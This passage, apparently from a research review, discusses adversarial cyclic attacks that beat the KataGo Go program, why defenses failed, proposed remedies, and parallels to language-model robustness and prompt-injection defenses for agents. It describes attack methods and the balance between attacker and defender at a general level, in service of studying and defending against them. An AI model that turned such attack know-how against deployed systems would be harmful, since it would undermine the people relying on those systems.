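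The announcement does not mention rings. There appears to be no published test of cyclic attacks against these networks, or against the larger convolutional ones that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. Greater strength alone is weak evidence of safety, because vulnerability rose with strength in the 2024 experiment. A useful test would be to train a new attacker against one of the current networks.

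## What the results were taken to show, June 2024 to 2026

Tseng and colleagues drew two conclusions that apply beyond Go. The first is that superhuman average play plus a simple defense does not guarantee robustness. One counterexample is enough to establish this, and KataGo provides several. The second, bolder conclusion is that if researchers cannot make such a strong program robust in a game as self-contained as Go, they will probably find it even harder in open-ended applications.

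### The argument from Go to other systems

The prediction rests on this argument:

1. Go is an unusually easy domain for robustness. Programs play far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting attack does not conflict with playing well.
2. Three natural defenses failed to make a Go program robust.
3. Most other domains are less favorable than Go, so robustness will probably be harder to achieve there.

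The experiments leave little doubt that the three defenses failed. It is less certain that Go is an easy case to defend, and the experiments undercut one reason for thinking so, which is KataGo's superhuman strength. That strength did not protect KataGo, and in the transformer experiment the stronger networks generally lost more often to the original attacker. If strength adds little robustness, a weaker system in another domain is not at a disadvantage because it is weaker. This finding supports the modest conclusion but removes one reason to believe the prediction about other domains.

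The limit on legal moves also protects a Go program less than it might seem to. An attacker has at most 361 points to choose from on each turn, far fewer options than someone typing a message to a chatbot, but can use the whole game, which lasts hundreds of moves, to set up a single mistake by the program. An attacker has much less opportunity to do this against a program that classifies one image at a time.

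The best of the three reasons is that strength and robustness don't conflict in Go. Image classifiers trained to resist misleading pictures can become less accurate on ordinary ones, but a perfect Go player would be both the strongest player and impossible to exploit. In practice, KataGo lost only a little of its ordinary strength over nine rounds of adversarial training. On the other hand, a Go program has to move or pass on every turn, while a chatbot can refuse a request and other systems can hand a doubtful case to a person.

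The attacker's access may also make Go unrepresentative. The victim was frozen, and the attacker could practice against it for as long as the researchers were willing to pay. Someone who attacks a company's chatbot through an account leaves a record, and the company can block the account or change the system. The Go results may therefore overstate the danger to such systems. They apply more directly to models that people can download and run privately, like KataGo. Even a closely watched system may still be vulnerable, because an attack developed against one system can work on another, as the cyclic attack did on Leela Zero.

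KataGo learned from games against itself, while language models learn first from human writing. If self-play is the main cause of KataGo's weakness, part of the lesson will apply only to systems trained that way.

Outside researchers mostly accepted the modest conclusion. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, from July 2024, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the study some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably as desired. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign thought the study left open how to build agents that people can trust, but he was less sure what it meant for the prospect of AI that surpasses people in every area. He thought the most important lesson was that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today." Gleave went further, saying that if researchers could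 not fix these problems in Go, they were unlikely to fix similar ones in ChatGPT soon.

The article made the defenses look weaker than they were. It reported win rates of 91% and 81% against the two kinds of adversarial training but left out how much the victims had searched. Those figures match the win rates of the gift and atari attackers against victims using 512 visits, and both attackers did far worse when the victims searched more.

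### One family of attacks or many

In February 2023, the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might have the right concepts apart from one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker would always find another. The essay described the second possibility as much more worrying and expressed hope that further research would settle the matter.

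The researchers' emphasis shifted between these possibilities. In June 2024, *Beyond the Board* presented the gift attack as an illustration of "evolving adversarial tactics." In the revised paper of January 2025, the researchers instead stressed that most of the reliably effective attacks were versions of the cyclic attack. Its abstract named two gaps, the failure of defenses to generalize and a lack of diversity in training. The abstract the AAAI conference published in April 2025 is closer to the older wording and does not mention cyclic attacks, so readers of only that version could miss the change.

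The two accounts have different implications for defenders. If new kinds of attack keep appearing, defenders cannot prepare for them by studying the old ones, and a program that has passed every known test may still be easy to beat. If most attacks belong to one family, the failure to stop them is more embarrassing, because Wu and the researchers knew what to fix, gave the networks many examples of it, and still did not get them to learn an idea that amateurs pick up in minutes. But the situation is also more hopeful, because a training method that taught the general idea would stop most of the known attacks at once.

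The results fit the later account better. Every attacker that won often against heavy search did so by capturing a ring.

Still, the experiments were more likely to find rings than other weaknesses, because most of the attackers descended from the original one and could already build rings. Of the two that started without this ability, the atari attacker also arrived at rings, but the gift attacker found a different weakness. Once an attacker can win with rings, training doesn't push it to find anything else, so it will be hard to tell how many other serious weaknesses KataGo has until someone removes this one.

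### Cheap defenses and the attacker's advantage

Tseng and colleagues judged that attackers have the advantage over defenders, although they found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it.

The two findings are compatible because the defender has to prepare for every attack, while the attacker needs only one that still works and can choose it after seeing the defense. The defender also has to find attacks before training against them. On average, each round took about 570 GPU-days to train the attacker and about 30 to train the victim. If KataGo had to learn 100 more variants separately, with the same compute for each, the defender would need about 60,000 GPU-days, twice as much as all of v9's training. An attacker who found one variant missing from the list would have used about 570 GPU-days.

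This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many variants there are or how much learning one would help with the next. If finding an attack took a tenth as much compute, the defender's total would fall to about 9,000 GPU-days. The defender would also need fewer examples if the network generalized better. The researchers thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

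How easily an attack can be reused also matters, not only how much compute it took to find. An attack that took months of computing to discover may be simple enough to learn by hand, and anyone who learns it can then use it with almost no effort until the developers respond.

### Proposed remedies

For this reason, the researchers mainly propose finding more attacks, of more kinds, with less compute. A doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), describes a method called MADRID that might help. It searches directly for situations that a game-playing program handles badly, without training an attacker, and favors varied failures over repeats of the same one. The thesis contrasts this with the KataGo attack, which relied on compute-intensive training and tree search. However, finding a position that the program misjudges doesn't provide a complete attack, because an opponent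 still has to steer the program into that position from an empty board.

Latent adversarial training alters the numbers that pass between the network's layers to cause a mistake, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. It doesn't require a search for real games, and it could cover weaknesses that no attacker has yet found. However, some of the altered states may not correspond to any position that could occur on a board.

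A third proposal is to replace ordinary self-play. In population-based training, a program faces many opponents with different strategies, so at least some of them may attack a group that the others wrongly consider safe. Other methods aim for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a game like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent could exploit a program that reached an equilibrium. DeepNash used a method of approximating one for the board game Stratego, whose tree of possible games is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's, so the size of Go is no obstacle in principle. But an approximation can leave gaps, and a good record against people would not reveal them, as KataGo's history shows.

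Finally, the developers could let the victim change while people are attacking it. It might detect a suspicious series of games or learn from each loss. This would make it harder to practice against the live program, but it would do little against someone who had practiced on a private copy first, at least until the live program had lost some games.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried these four remedies in Go. The experiment by Ju and colleagues used none of them; it changed only the network's design.

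### What "superhuman" means

The attacks also started an argument about whether programs like KataGo deserve to be called superhuman. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argued that people should stop using the word for them, since strong human players could now beat the best programs. A critic replied that this was misleading because the players were carrying out a strategy that another program had found with a large amount of compute. If someone beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by consulting a perfect simulation of him millions of times, the critic argued, it would be doubtful whether that person had really beaten him.

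The author compared this with ordinary preparation. Chess players use computers to study their opponents' games, and nobody credits the computer with the win. On this view, only the result counts. The comparison is fair to Pelrine, who played without help, but no human champion has to face an opponent who has practiced against an exact copy of the champion that never learns.

Ratings cannot settle the dispute. The original attacker loses to beginners, but Tony Wang pointed out in the same discussion that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human as often as the attacker beat ELF OpenGo would have a rating of about 3,245, among the 250 best in the world.

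Both the attackers and KataGo's developer came to qualify the word "superhuman." Gleave told Scientific American that the researchers had started to say "typically superhuman." Wu called strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. The average is more useful to someone who wants KataGo to analyze a normal game, but the worst case matters more for a system that will face people looking for its mistakes.

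### Human games against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul, starting each game with two extra stones on the board. The stones were worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns.

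Shin lost the opening game. According to an earlier report, 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), KataGo's unusual third move spoiled Shin's preparation, and a slightly inaccurate move later forced Shin into a fight that KataGo won. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards.

In the next game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening that had defeated the researchers' transformer. He used it for an ordinary purpose, to fill much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to recover the 17 points. Shin got through a difficult middle game and won by 4.5 points. 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that the final game ended in an 11.5-point win.

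None of these accounts describes a cyclic attack. Shin won by protecting an advantage with good moves, so the match is evidence about ordinary strength. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the best human needs about two stones to compete with KataGo under these time limits. Pelrine, an amateur, had given a version of the program nine stones and still won. The difference shows that success with the cyclic attack depends little on a player's general strength.

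Some coverage omitted the distinction. In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* credited Shin with the first human victory over KataGo, although Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier by exploiting its weakness. The headline also left out the handicap.

Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, described how to exploit Go programs in a livestream in August 2026. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post by a user of a Chinese news portal, quotes Ke as saying that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play badly. A player makes confusing moves, the program follows along, and its position gradually collapses. Ke said this works even when the program starts with nine extra stones, and attributed it to a bug in the program, not to real playing strength.

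Ke also said that researchers first used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and that people then found they could do the same. This sounds like the cyclic attack, though the post never mentions rings. The post includes no game records and doesn't make clear which current programs Ke meant, so it is weak evidence that the attack still works on the networks of 2026. Ke's belief that the method would have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 is plausible because many similar programs share the weakness, but nobody can check it against those games.

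### Language models

Gleave's prediction about ChatGPT raised the question of whether language models would follow the same pattern as KataGo. Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth examined this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), using models that sort text into categories. Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. Attacks worked better as attackers used more compute, even against adversarially trained models, and these gains outpaced what defenders gained from more training.

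This matches the findings in Go, but Howe and colleagues also found signs that larger models with adversarial training might give the defender the advantage in the long run. Tseng and colleagues did not test whether KataGo's larger networks learn defenses more efficiently. They found that stronger networks were often more vulnerable, but those networks had no adversarial training, so the finding does not contradict the possibility of a long-run advantage for the defender.

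*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) used a defense more like the nine rounds of attack and defense in Go, training a language model in a game against another model that was learning to attack it. The defended model resisted adaptive attacks significantly better than the comparison models did. Adaptive attacks still generally succeeded more often than a fixed set of test prompts, so here too a test with old attacks would have overstated the model's robustness.

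*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the most robust defenses for AI agents that read untrusted text restricted where an agent's instructions to its tools could come from, instead of trying to recognize malicious text. Go has no obvious equivalent, since a program has to evaluate whatever position its opponent creates.
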